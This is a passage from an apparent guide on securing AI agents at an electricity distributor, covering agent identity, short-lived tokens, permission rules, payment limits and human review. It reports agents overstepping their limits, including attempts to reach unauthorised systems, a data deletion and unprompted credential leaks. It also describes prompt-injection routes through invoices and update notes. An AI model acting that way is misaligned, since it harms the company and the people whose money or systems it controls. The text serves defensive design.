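Refusing access also has risks, because the work then waits for people. Attackers, who have AI as well, can use a security hole until the server is patched. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026), the OCC said in May that AI was making attacks on financial institutions faster, larger and more sophisticated, but that banks could also use it to defend themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate said in its July statement that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. The OCC had also warned that underinvestment in new technology may threaten banks' long-term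 performance, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025).

None of these assessments by regulators and security officials measures how much faster a company patches its servers with an agent, or how many break-ins the faster patching prevents. The warning about investment concerns a bank's business as a whole, so it is little help in deciding whether to let an agent restart a server.

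Suppose the distributor's staff take 14 days to patch all 300 servers at a steady pace, and an agent with full access takes two. Each server then stays exposed for an average of seven days with staff and one day with the agent, so the agent cuts exposure by 1,800 server-days per update. If the propose-only arrangement takes four days, the average exposure is two days, and the distributor avoids 1,500 of those server-days without giving the agent control of the servers. These durations are invented, and the distributor would need to find out its own. A company whose administrators take a week to approve each list would gain much less.

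How much access to grant also depends on why patching is delayed. If nobody has had time to read the update notes, an agent with read-only access can solve most of the problem. But if the servers are waiting because billing can't stop before the end of the month, wider access would speed up patching only by letting the agent interrupt billing.

A fair comparison also has to count people's mistakes. If clerks send one payment in 5,000 to the wrong account (an assumed figure), an agent that does so once in 10,000 is better on average. The agent could still do worse in a given month, because a fraudster who finds an invoice that deceives it can send that invoice repeatedly. The daily limit on payments would contain that loss.

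The case for wider access is strongest when attackers are already exploiting a flaw and patching is urgent. The distributor could agree in advance that the patching agent's sponsor may let the agent install one named update on ordinary servers for 24 hours (an assumed period). This permission would exclude the gateway and expire automatically.

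## Giving each agent an identity and narrow permissions

The distributor has decided what its patching agent may do, but its systems don't yet enforce those limits. The agent still logs in through a shared service account that can change all 2,300 machines. To enforce the limits, the distributor has to give the agent its own identity and configure its systems to block anything outside the agent's permissions.

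### One request, from registration to expiry

Suppose the agent is about to install a security update on 50 laptops. The company's scheduling software has opened a change ticket, a record of authorised work, that lists the update and the laptops.

The distributor will already have registered the agent, since an intruder's account could otherwise pass for an agent's. The register entry gives the agent's name, sponsor, purpose, model version, tools and end date. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, asks whether such details should be fixed or vary with the task. The distributor can sensibly fix the name and sponsor and put the details of each task in that task's credential.

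When the agent starts, its controlling program has to prove that it is the program in the register. It uses a private key to sign a fresh message from the company's identity service, which checks the signature. SPIFFE, an open framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, supports this. In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe a platform they built that creates a certificate when an agent starts and deletes it when the agent stops. Companies that skip this step often rely on a fixed API key, in effect a password for programs. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, such a key works for anyone who obtains it. Proof of identity covers only the program, so it still succeeds when a hidden instruction has misled the model.

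The identity service then issues a token that is valid only for this task and expires after 15 minutes. The token contains the agent's name, the ticket number, the update and the list of laptops. The ticket has to come from outside the agent, because a misled agent could otherwise open one for itself. The service can also tie the token to the agent's private key, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. If the agent instead had a single credential for all its work, a stolen copy could still work months later.

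Next, the model writes a tool call to install the update, and the policy decision point allows or refuses it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for making this decision at every tool call rather than once when the agent starts. In the paper's scheme, the decision depends on who passed authority to whom, the operation, its target and arguments, the limits of the delegation, the time, and evidence of where the request came from.

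The policy decision point refuses any call that no rule allows. Security specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, call this the most critical design pattern for agent security, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). Without this check, the deployment tool will install software wherever its account permits.

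The access check should run outside the agent. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four popular open-source agents that people run on their own computers. In all four, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming messages. An attacker who took over the message-processing code could probably tamper with the access check too. Managed business products often separate the two better, but a buyer should ask the vendor whether a particular product does.

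A separate program, called a broker, then carries out the approved call. The broker holds the deployment tool's password, uses it to run the installation, and returns the result to the model without the password, because the model might disclose a password that appeared in its input. The agent's own token only lets it request this one update from the broker.

SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by Okta. Researchers asked an agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, and without being asked, it entered all its stored passwords, API keys and a GitHub token in a visible field. Another agent handed over a token and only then warned that someone should revoke it. These are individual cases from a company that sells identity software, but they show why a warning in the agent's instructions is a poor substitute for keeping secrets elsewhere. However, the broker holds the secrets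 for many tools, so attackers will want to break into it.

The token expires after 15 minutes, or sooner if the last laptop has reported back. The broker then starts no new installations, but it lets any already under way finish, since stopping halfway could leave a laptop unusable. If the web-domain token at PocketOS had expired when the domain work was done, the deletion would have failed. Expiry also means staff don't have to remember to close the access, although they still need a way to revoke a token in an emergency.

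### How much exposure expiry removes

A standing credential is usable 8,760 hours a year. An update for all 2,000 laptops takes 40 batches, so five updates a year (an assumed figure) would require 200 tasks. At 15 minutes per task, the agent would need credentials for 50 hours, or about 0.6% of the year. With monthly updates, it would need them for 120 hours, or 1.4%. A thief who copied a token at a random moment during a task would have an average of seven and a half minutes left to use it.

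The 0.6% figure measures how long stolen credentials would work, not the chance of an attack. It is of little use for judging the risk of prompt injection, because a hidden instruction takes effect while the agent is working, when its credentials are valid. An agent can also do a lot of damage before a short-lived token expires. A 15-minute token lasts a hundred times as long as the deletion at PocketOS took.

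An attacker who controls the agent's program can wait for the next ticket instead of stealing a token. Because the agent's private key also exists between tasks, the identity service should refuse to issue a token unless a ticket is open. Stored memory is another weakness. The platform that Benkovich and Valkov describe deletes an idle agent's network identity after five minutes by default, but keeps its files and conversation history for the next session. A malicious instruction saved in those files could still be there when the agent returns with a new certificate.

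Short-lived credentials also make patching depend on the identity service. If that service fails during an emergency, the agent can't install anything, so the distributor needs administrators who can patch by hand.

### Recording both the person and the agent

The patching agent works from a schedule, often with nobody present, so it needs only its own identity. The payment agent reads the accounts mailbox on a clerk's behalf, and the distributor wants the log to name both of them. Token exchange, an extension of the OAuth standard, makes this possible:

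1. The clerk logs in and receives a token.
2. The agent's controlling program sends the identity service two tokens, the clerk's and the agent's, and requests access to the mailbox.
3. The identity service checks both and issues a new token, with the clerk in its "subject" field and the agent in its "actor" field. The token works only on the mail system, only for reading, and for ten minutes (an assumed period).
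4. The mail system checks the new token and records both names.

The operator has to configure this carefully, because the standard also permits a token that contains only the clerk's name, and the log would then look as if she had opened the email herself. Adding the agent's name to the token also doesn't automatically narrow the agent's rights. The identity service should grant only the rights that the clerk and the agent both have. If the clerk can delete email but the agent may only read it, the new token should allow only reading.

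The same rule protects against a confused deputy. Help Net Security cites specialists who apply it to data, saying that an agent acting for someone shouldn't be able to retrieve a record that the person can't retrieve through the normal application.

| | Person's own login | Agent's own identity | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Everything the person may do | Whatever the operator gave the agent, whoever asks | Only what both may do |
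| Names in the log | The person | The agent | Both |
| Work with nobody present | Possible while the login stays open | Possible | Possible while the person's authorisation lasts |
| When the person leaves | Access ends once the company closes the account | Access continues | The service issues no new tokens |
| Main weakness | Nobody can separate the agent's actions from the person's | A confused deputy | Every system involved has to support it |

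Recording both names still doesn't prove that the clerk wanted a particular action. She may have asked the agent to check invoices, and an instruction hidden in one of them led it to search her email for contracts. The log would correctly show the agent acting for the clerk. An investigator would need her original request to find out what she asked for, so the distributor should store the request's reference number with the log entry.

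### When an agent hands work to another agent

The patching agent might start a sub-agent to check that the laptops are running the new version. The sub-agent doesn't need the right to install anything. Surapani and colleagues describe well-designed delegation as "monotonically attenuating", which means that authority can shrink at each handover but never grow. In the distributor's case, it could shrink like this:

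- The scheduled work covers one update on 2,000 laptops over two nights.
- The patching agent's token covers that update on 50 laptops for 15 minutes.
- The checking sub-agent's token allows it to read the version numbers on those 50 laptops for five minutes, and it can't start another agent.

The identity service has to issue the sub-agent its own token, after confirming that the token grants no rights the patching agent lacks and expires no later than the patching agent's token. If the patching agent lent out its own token instead, the sub-agent could install software, and the sub-agent's actions would appear in the log under the patching agent's name.

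Access is harder to control when delegation passes through several agents. Token exchange can record earlier agents in nested actor fields, but under the standard these are only informational, and the current actor is the only one considered in the access decision. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* notes that acting "on behalf of" someone works for a single handover but doesn't settle what happens when one agent delegates to a second, which then calls a third. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to carry the context of the original request along the chain so that rights narrow at each step.

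Rights can be dangerous in combination even when each handover narrows them. Parkinson and colleagues propose that no session should combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel for changing systems or sending information out. A right still counts toward this limit after the agent gives it back, because whatever the agent read is still in its memory. Sub-agents inherit the count.

The proposal also applies a cost multiplier to each request for extra rights, which rises as the agent approaches the forbidden combination of three properties. The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one property and 3 for an agent with two. An agent with two cannot acquire the third. Nobody has tested this design. The distributor's patching agent would already break the rule, since it reads outside update notes, changes laptops and reads system logs that may contain sensitive data. To comply, the distributor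 could have a separate agent read the logs.

Agents that the company authorised separately can also create a risk through their combined permissions. Suppose the patching agent saves a weekly report to a shared folder that the payment agent can read. An instruction hidden in update notes could pass into the report and from there to the payment agent. Neither agent has obviously excessive permissions, so a company that reviewed them one at a time would miss the connection.

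*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a way to find such links. The method draws an arrow between two agents if one can write something the other can read, or if they can exchange messages. It treats messaging as two-way because a sub-agent's reply can carry an instruction back to the agent that started it. It then scores how far apart in the company the two agents' powers lie. The basic score is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both agents' resources. The score is 0.5 if only the whole company contains both (D = 0) and 0.125 if they are within one department (D = 1). A factor between 1 and 2 raises the score for sensitive resources.

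The operator chooses the score above which a link deserves attention. A high score doesn't show that information has ever passed between the agents, and Parisel illustrates the method with an invented company. The method could still give the distributor a short list of connections to review.

### Permission limits at five levels

An instruction such as "may update laptops" is too vague for a policy decision point. The distributor can make it precise by setting limits at five levels.

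| Level | Limit for the patching agent | Example of what it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | Inventory, update notes, system logs, laptop installer, problem report | The model choosing a general command line |
| Calls allowed | Install updates but never remove them | Uninstalling updates after misreading "clear the old updates" |
| Arguments allowed | The update and laptops on the ticket, 50 at most | Updating the gateway, or all 2,000 laptops at once |
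| Data returned | Laptop name, version, and success or error code | A password in an error message reaching the model |
| Authority passed on | Reading version numbers on the same laptops | A sub-agent installing software |

Hiding a tool from the model makes a call less likely but may not prevent it, so the policy decision point also has to refuse the call. The limit on returned data has to apply before the data reaches the model, because once the model has the data, it can repeat it anywhere it can write.

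A rule for the laptop installer might look like this in pseudocode:

```
RULE install_on_laptops

ALLOW the call if all of these are true:
    agent = patching-agent
    token is valid and belongs to this ticket
    ticket is open
    tool = install_update
    update = the update on the ticket
    every target is a laptop on the ticket
    number of targets <= 50
    failed laptops in this batch <= 2

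RETURN only:
    laptop name, installed version, success or error code

PASS ON only:
    read_version, for the same laptops,
    until the token expires or sooner

OTHERWISE:
    refuse the call and record it
```

Ordinary code can check every condition, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer, however persuasive the text that led to the request. Help Net Security mentions Cedar and Open Policy Agent, two systems for writing and running such rules. If someone adds a tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use it, which is safer than allowing access by default.

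The rule still allows some harmful requests. If an attacker gets a malicious update onto the ticket, the request meets every condition and the broker installs the update. The same happens if an administrator schedules the wrong update.

When the rule refuses a call, the problem-report tool gives the patching agent a permitted way to stop.

### What task-level permissions achieved in tests

The distributor can write a fixed rule because updating laptops is much the same job every time. A general-purpose office assistant gets a different request every few minutes, and nobody could write a ticket for each. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether a language model could read each request and select the agent's permissions before it starts work.

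The experiment used 600 written requests from an invented company with six departments. Each request had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed, out of 15. Noyan trained a small model on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The full system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, the model selects it, and no company rule forbids the combination. Each permission adds one to three points of exposure, depending on its risk, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31.

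Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure. Also having the model select permissions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%. The gap is good evidence that a job requires far more permissions than any one of its tasks. But removing permissions that a task needs also raises the score, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

Noyan compared the small model, a version of RoBERTa-large, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model. Precision in the table is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged across the 15 types.

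| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks denied at least one needed permission | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks given at least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| Precision | 0.897 | 0.842 |

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for using the system to block requests. It had to wrongly deny requests in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Haiku's most permissive setting came close on denials, at 10%, but its precision was only 0.697. For now, the system looks more useful for recording the requests it would have refused than for blocking them.

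The company rules added no measurable benefit beyond the model's selection. When Noyan bypassed the model, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

Nobody attacked an agent in this experiment, so the 84.4% figure doesn't measure the share of attacks the system would stop. An attacker who can influence the wording of a request could get the model to grant more permissions than the real task needs. An agent that needs a dangerous permission for its task can also still misuse it.

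Noyan did not time the two models side by side. Published benchmarks suggest that Haiku takes 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to start answering, while a model like RoBERTa-large takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Wrongful refusals would cause a longer delay. If the patching agent had the same 21% refusal rate on its assumed 3,600 runs a year, administrators would have to deal with 756 refusals, which would take 126 hours at an assumed ten minutes each. Patching is repetitive enough for fixed rules to do much better, so the distributor has little reason to use a model for this decision.

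Evidence from live systems is thinner. Benkovich and Valkov released working software that refuses access by default and keeps secrets out of the part of the system that runs the model. They evaluated it by comparing its features with those of four other platforms, and report no attack tests, refusal rates or delays. After reviewing 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues concluded that few documented deployments reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

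### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, published the concept paper as a draft in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper proposes a project and sets no requirements for companies. It includes questions about how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

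Booth and colleagues restrict the first stage of the project to agents inside an organisation. They suggest demonstrations with office assistants, security agents, and agents that develop and deploy software. They plan to rely mostly on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, and they also list SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts automatically across systems. SCIM could help the distributor close all of a retired agent's accounts at once.

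The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk on 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's August blog post, which drew on these responses, warns against sharing credentials, keeping them for too long, granting broad access, and relying too heavily on human approval, all habits that long predate agents.

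On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They apply to all such tokens, so they would have been as relevant to the Drift theft as to a patching agent. That month, the NCCoE also outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development and operations, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

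NIST set out ten design principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

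The NCCoE has yet to publish a detailed practice guide with example systems from its laboratory. In mid-November, the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the security chief of Trellix, a cybersecurity company, described the government's efforts as "barely starting".

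That fairly describes the guidance on agents, but much of the underlying technology is older and ready to use. NIST says organisations can already issue narrowly scoped tokens that work only with a particular system. The distributor could therefore build the patching agent's laptop request now, with a fixed rule and a single handover to the checking sub-agent. It would be wise to avoid longer chains of agents until the standards for them are settled.

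## Approving payments and other high-impact actions

An agent with narrow permissions can still misuse the ones it has. If a payment agent is allowed to release money, the finance system will accept any payment that meets its rules, including a fraudulent one. Long before AI, companies handled the same problem with staff by dividing sensitive processes among several people and requiring approval for the riskiest steps. Dividing the work also suits agents, but approval is less dependable because agents can produce requests faster than people can review them.

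### Separation of duties in a payment process

A company usually pays a new supplier in four steps:

1. **Supplier creation:** someone checks that the supplier is genuine and enters its name and bank details in the finance system.
2. **Invoice matching:** someone compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived.
3. **Approval:** someone with authority over the budget confirms that the company should pay.
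4. **Release:** someone sends the payment instruction to the bank.

Separation of duties assigns these steps to different people, so fraud requires at least two of them to cooperate and an honest mistake has to get past at least two. An agent that performs more than one of these steps removes this protection.

| Steps combined | What a misled agent could do |
|---|---|
| Supplier creation and release | Replace a supplier's bank details, then pay the new account |
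| Supplier creation and matching | Invent a supplier and present its invoice as checked |
| Matching and approval | Approve a false invoice on the strength of its own check |
| Approval and release | Pay anything in the queue |

No agent should have any of these combinations for the same payment. The distributor has already removed the payment agent's right to change bank details. The agent now matches invoices and proposes payments, a clerk approves them, and a broker program that holds the bank credentials sends them. A different clerk creates the supplier records.

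In the second stage of the distributor's plan, the agent may release payments of up to £500 without a clerk. To keep the agent from doing both the matching and the approval, the head of finance can approve a narrow category of payments in advance. The policy decision point then checks that each payment falls within that category. Anyone who can edit the category's rules should have no right to create suppliers or propose payments.

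Using two agents doesn't necessarily separate two duties. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security company, recommends dividing a workflow among agents and giving each only the privileges it needs for its actions. This limits what each agent can do alone. But if an approving agent acts on messages from a matching agent, an instruction hidden in an invoice can pass from one to the other and cause them to complete both steps.

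A company can also accidentally let the payment agent both propose and approve a payment. The agent reads the accounts mailbox. If the finance system sends the clerk's approval link to that mailbox, and opening the link is enough to approve the payment, the agent could approve its own proposal. The clerk should approve payments in a system the agent can't reach, and confirm each one with a physical security key.

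### Backups, accounts and security tools

The same reasoning applies wherever one action removes the protection against another. An agent that can delete both a database and its backups can cause permanent data loss. An agent that can create an account and set that account's permissions can give an intruder a way back in. An agent that can switch off a security tool may be able to hide whatever it does next.

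Tests at a large life insurance company suggest that these risks are realistic. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents could be manipulated into trying to access unauthorised systems, and that one tried to delete data files.

An operator could divide the work as follows, with the waiting times assumed.

| Action | What the agent may do | What others do |
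|---|---|---|
| Deleting backups | List backups that have passed their expiry date | A backup administrator approves the list, and a script deletes them after seven days |
| Changing accounts | Prepare a request for an account or extra rights | A manager approves the request, and an administrator outside that team makes the change |
| Disabling a security tool | Report that the tool is blocking an update | The security team decides, and a script switches the tool back on after an hour |

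The agent should also have no influence over who the approvers are. If it can add an account to the approvers' group or reset an approver's password, it can approve its own requests.

### Limits for the payment agent

The payment agent was originally allowed to release payments of up to £10,000 each. An attacker who got it to make 50 payments of £9,900 would move £495,000 without exceeding that limit. On a day with 500 invoices, 50 extra payments might not attract attention. Lowering the limit to £500 would help only a little by itself, because the attacker could move the same sum in 990 payments.

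The distributor therefore needs limits that account for earlier payments, the age of the payee's bank details and the time available to cancel. The first two limits below come from the second stage of its plan, and all the figures are assumed.

| Limit | Rule | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Single payment | £500 | One large fraudulent payment |
| Cumulative total | £5,000 in any 24 hours | Many small payments in quick succession |
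| Total per supplier | £1,000 in any 30 days | One large invoice split into parts |
| New payee | A person approves every payment until the bank details are 90 days old | Payments to an account the company doesn't know |
| Time delay | The money leaves at noon on the next working day | Losses that staff could have stopped if they had seen them in time |

These limits reduce the most an attacker could take in a day from £495,000 in the example to £5,000. If nobody noticed for 30 days, the daily limit alone would still allow a loss of £150,000. But with the limit per supplier, the attacker would need 150 supplier accounts to collect it, all with bank details at least 90 days old.

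The new-payee limit is probably the most useful against forged invoices, since the criminal usually wants the money sent to an account the company has never paid. It does little against a genuine supplier that inflates its bills. Its effectiveness also depends on how the clerk checks new details. According to MeriTalk, Dan Carroll of Dell Federal advises calling back on a known number, because a familiar voice or face on a video call may no longer prove who someone is.

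A time delay protects the money only if someone reviews the pending payments, so a clerk should receive the list each afternoon and be able to cancel any of them. The delay does little harm when invoices are due in 30 days. Urgent payments can go to a person for approval instead.

If the total reset at midnight, the agent could exceed the limit by releasing £5,000 just before midnight and another £5,000 just after. Two copies of the agent could also exceed it by requesting payments at the same moment. If £4,800 has already gone out and each copy asks to release £200, either payment would be acceptable alone, but together they would bring the total to £5,200. To prevent this, the policy decision point has to reserve the money for one request before it considers the next.

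These limits leave most of the work with the clerks. Assuming small invoices average £100, the daily total covers 50 of them, and clerks still have to approve the other 450. If each approval takes one minute, the agent saves them 50 minutes a day. The distributor would probably save more time by having a script match standard invoices so that clerks can approve them faster.

### When an agent has to ask

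In its final advice of October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) tells financial firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It adds that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, CNA reports. Firms choose the triggers themselves, based on the risks of each application, according to InfoCom's Greek-language news report *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The level of oversight should reflect the materiality and risk of each use and the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, five factors the FSB had already listed in its June draft.

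The draft's example of a high-risk action was a financial transaction above a certain threshold, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). As the 50 payments of £9,900 show, the size of a single payment is a weak trigger when a firm uses nothing else. The distributor could base a fuller set on the five factors:

- **Materiality:** the payment would exceed one of the agent's limits.
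- **Risk:** the supplier's bank details are less than 90 days old.
- **Autonomy:** no employee placed the order behind the invoice.
- **Complexity:** the invoice covers several orders or deliveries.
- **Explainability:** the agent can't identify the order and delivery record that account for the amount.

Ordinary code outside the agent should check for each trigger, because an instruction such as "ask a person if you are unsure" leaves the decision to the model. A model that is following a hidden instruction may not indicate any uncertainty.

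In its response to the draft, JPMorganChase lists "escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions" among the practices it has identified for governing agents. It also lists human override mechanisms and circuit breakers, which automatically stop an agent when its activity crosses a limit. The list shows what the bank considers good practice, which is weaker evidence than a record of how well the controls work.

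### What a reviewer needs

A trigger achieves little if the person who receives the request approves everything. The OCC, the US bank supervisor, warns that someone who just clicks "approve" doesn't provide real oversight, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says reviewers may need enough knowledge, information and time to judge an action, and the power to refuse, change or stop it.

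For a payment, the clerk should see:

- the supplier's name and bank account, taken directly from the finance system
- when those details last changed, and who changed them
- the invoice, purchase order and delivery record
- the total paid to that supplier in the past 30 days
- the trigger that sent the payment for review
- the deadline for cancelling it.

She shouldn't have to rely on the agent's summary, because a misled agent can produce a misleading one, as the 2025 prompt-injection competition showed.

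Besides approving or rejecting a payment, the clerk should be able to correct the amount, hold the payment while she calls the supplier, or suspend the agent. If she doesn't respond, the request should expire. Her approval should apply only to the supplier, account and amount she saw. Otherwise, a misled agent could get approval for a harmless payment and then change the account number.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) recommends that the reviewer be comfortable saying "If this is wrong, it's on me" before release. This test is a good way for a clerk to judge whether she has seen enough, but using it to assign blame would be unfair if her employer allowed her only five seconds per payment.

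### Review load and approval fatigue

Suppose the distributor adds more agents until together they issue 45,000 commands a day (assumed). If 1% of the commands go to a person and each review takes two minutes, the reviewers need 15 hours a day:

45,000 × 0.01 × 2 minutes = 900 minutes = 15 hours

That is a full day's work for two people, with no breaks. If the agents also run at weekends, the work comes to 105 hours a week, or nearly three full-time jobs. Requests may also arrive in bursts. One reviewer can handle 30 an hour, so if 100 arrived just before a night's maintenance, that reviewer would need more than three hours to review them.

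Reviewers with this workload are at risk of approval fatigue (approving requests by habit after seeing many harmless ones) and automation bias (trusting a computer's recommendation more than the evidence justifies). Assuming one request in 1,000 is harmful, the distributor's reviewers will see about one harmful request every two days, among some 900 harmless ones.

The OCC recognises the problem. Greenberg Traurig says oversight may suffer when reviewers face many approvals or have too little time to intervene. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) argues that the European Union's AI Act lacks evidence for its claim that oversight is effective. It cites an earlier warning that having a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell".

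Attackers could also cause reviewer fatigue deliberately. Stephen T, an individual who responded to the FSB's draft, suggests they could generate large numbers of harmless-looking requests until reviewers approve them by reflex. This is plausible, and limiting how many requests an agent can submit per hour would make the attack harder.

These arguments and warnings don't include measurements, so an operator can't use them to predict how many harmful requests its own reviewers will miss. It can estimate this by planting false proposals among the real ones and blocking the payment if a reviewer approves one. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. If reviewers miss 3 of 30 planted proposals, the best estimate of their miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. If they miss 30 of 300, the interval narrows to about 7% to 14%. The planted proposals may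 also help reviewers stay alert.

Checking only a sample would reduce the load. The State of Oregon accepts sampling as sufficient human review for some repetitive processes, such as using AI to read scanned text. For payments, sampling is better at finding repeated fraud than a single theft. Suppose each payment has a 5% chance of being checked, and clerks recognise every fraudulent payment they check. They would have a 5% chance of catching a single fraudulent payment, but a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 (1 − 0.95^50). If they made these checks during the time delay, they could then cancel the rest.

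### The dispute over constant human involvement

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, two US officials took different positions on keeping humans involved in AI agents' work. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. According to MeriTalk, he preferred to let the tools do the work and report back to employees, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring as safeguards.

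The OCC distinguishes between a human in the loop, who reviews an action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the practical ability to intervene.

Rojas has the stronger case if a human in the loop must approve every command. Reviewing 45,000 commands a day at two minutes each would take 1,500 hours, the work of 200 people. Few organisations could justify that expense, and many of the reviewers would probably end up approving commands without reading them.

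The best argument for Phogat's position is that some actions can't be undone. At PocketOS, reporting the deletion afterward would have been no substitute for refusing it. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) makes a related distinction between the risks of a system that recommends actions, subject to meaningful human approval, and those of one that initiates payments while staff merely monitor it.

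The staff shortage that Rojas describes is also a problem for his proposal, because someone has to read the agents' reports and investigate the alerts. An agency that can't review 450 requests a day might not be able to investigate that many alerts.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if people approve only the actions that could do serious or permanent harm. The distributor can refuse some actions, decide routine ones by fixed rules, and send the rest to a person. If that reduced the reviewed share from 1% to 0.2% of commands, review would take three hours a day. Reviewers could then spend longer on each request.

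### A second AI as reviewer

An operator can also have a second AI check the first one's work. The FSB's June draft includes this approach, which The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* links to the limits of human review at scale. A model can check hundreds of invoices quickly without getting tired, but it may miss the same errors as the agent or reviewer it is supposed to back up.

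Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful payments, and a payment goes through only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, 1% of harmful payments will get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the reviewers are copies of one model and miss exactly the same payments, 10% will get past both, because the second copy catches nothing that the first missed.

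| Relationship between the reviewers' errors | Harmful payments both miss | Out of 1,000 harmful payments |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 10 |
| Partly shared (correlation of 0.5) | 5.5% | 55 |
| Identical | 10% | 100 |

The general formula is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend requiring several agents and a person to agree on a high-stakes action. This offers less protection if the agents are copies of the same model given the same instructions and the same invoice, because they are likely to make many of the same errors.

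Using a model from another supplier as the second reviewer should make the two reviewers' errors less alike, but may not make them independent. For example, Anthropic built its 2026 injection test from attacks that had each worked on several models. Attackers can also look for invoices that get past both reviewers and send them repeatedly, and the average miss rate then no longer applies.

If the reviewing model reads the whole invoice, it may follow the same hidden instruction as the payment agent. The distributor could instead have a script give it only the account number, amount, order and payment history from the finance system. Even a copy of the same model might then catch some of the agent's errors, because it wouldn't see the attacker's text. The reviewing model should have no tools and should be able only to pass the payment or refer it to a person.

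A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If two independent reviewers each wrongly stop 2% of genuine invoices, together they will stop about 20 of the 500 each day, compared with 10 for one reviewer.

When a trigger requires a person's approval, the model's answer shouldn't replace that approval, but it can still influence the person. Suppose the model misses 10% of harmful payments, and a clerk who sees its answer checks less carefully and misses 40% of the harmful payments the model passed. Together they would miss 4% of all harmful payments. If the clerk worked independently and missed 10%, they would miss only 1%. The finance system should therefore hide the model's answer until the clerk has recorded her decision.

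## Separating agents from industrial control systems

The distributor's two agents have no accounts on its control systems, but a mistake or an attack in the office can still interrupt the electricity supply.

### How office systems reach the plant

The login directory, a central list of accounts that other computers check when someone logs in, can give an agent the most power over the plant. If the control room uses the office directory, an agent that can reset passwords there can log in as a control engineer. It could then reach the breakers, even though nobody gave it a control-system account.

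The distributor has already barred its patching agent from changing the remote-access gateway. But as long as the gateway accepts office accounts, an intruder with an engineer's office password can use it to reach the substations.

Engineering files include network drawings and the settings for relays, the devices that detect a fault and signal a breaker to open. An agent that can only read these files could leak them to someone planning an attack. An agent that can edit them could cause a relay to be set wrongly without ever connecting to the plant, because an engineer may later load the altered setting, believing it to be the approved one.

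A patch server stores updates and distributes them to other computers. If control-room machines fetch their updates from the office patch server, a bad update meant for laptops could also reach the control room.

Losing a billing or scheduling system can stop physical work even if the system has no technical connection to the plant. A company that can't measure or bill for its deliveries may decide to suspend them. The distributor would be very unlikely to cut off 600,000 customers for that reason, but if it lost its scheduling system, it might not know which crews were working on which lines, and would then have to postpone switching until it found out.

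### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

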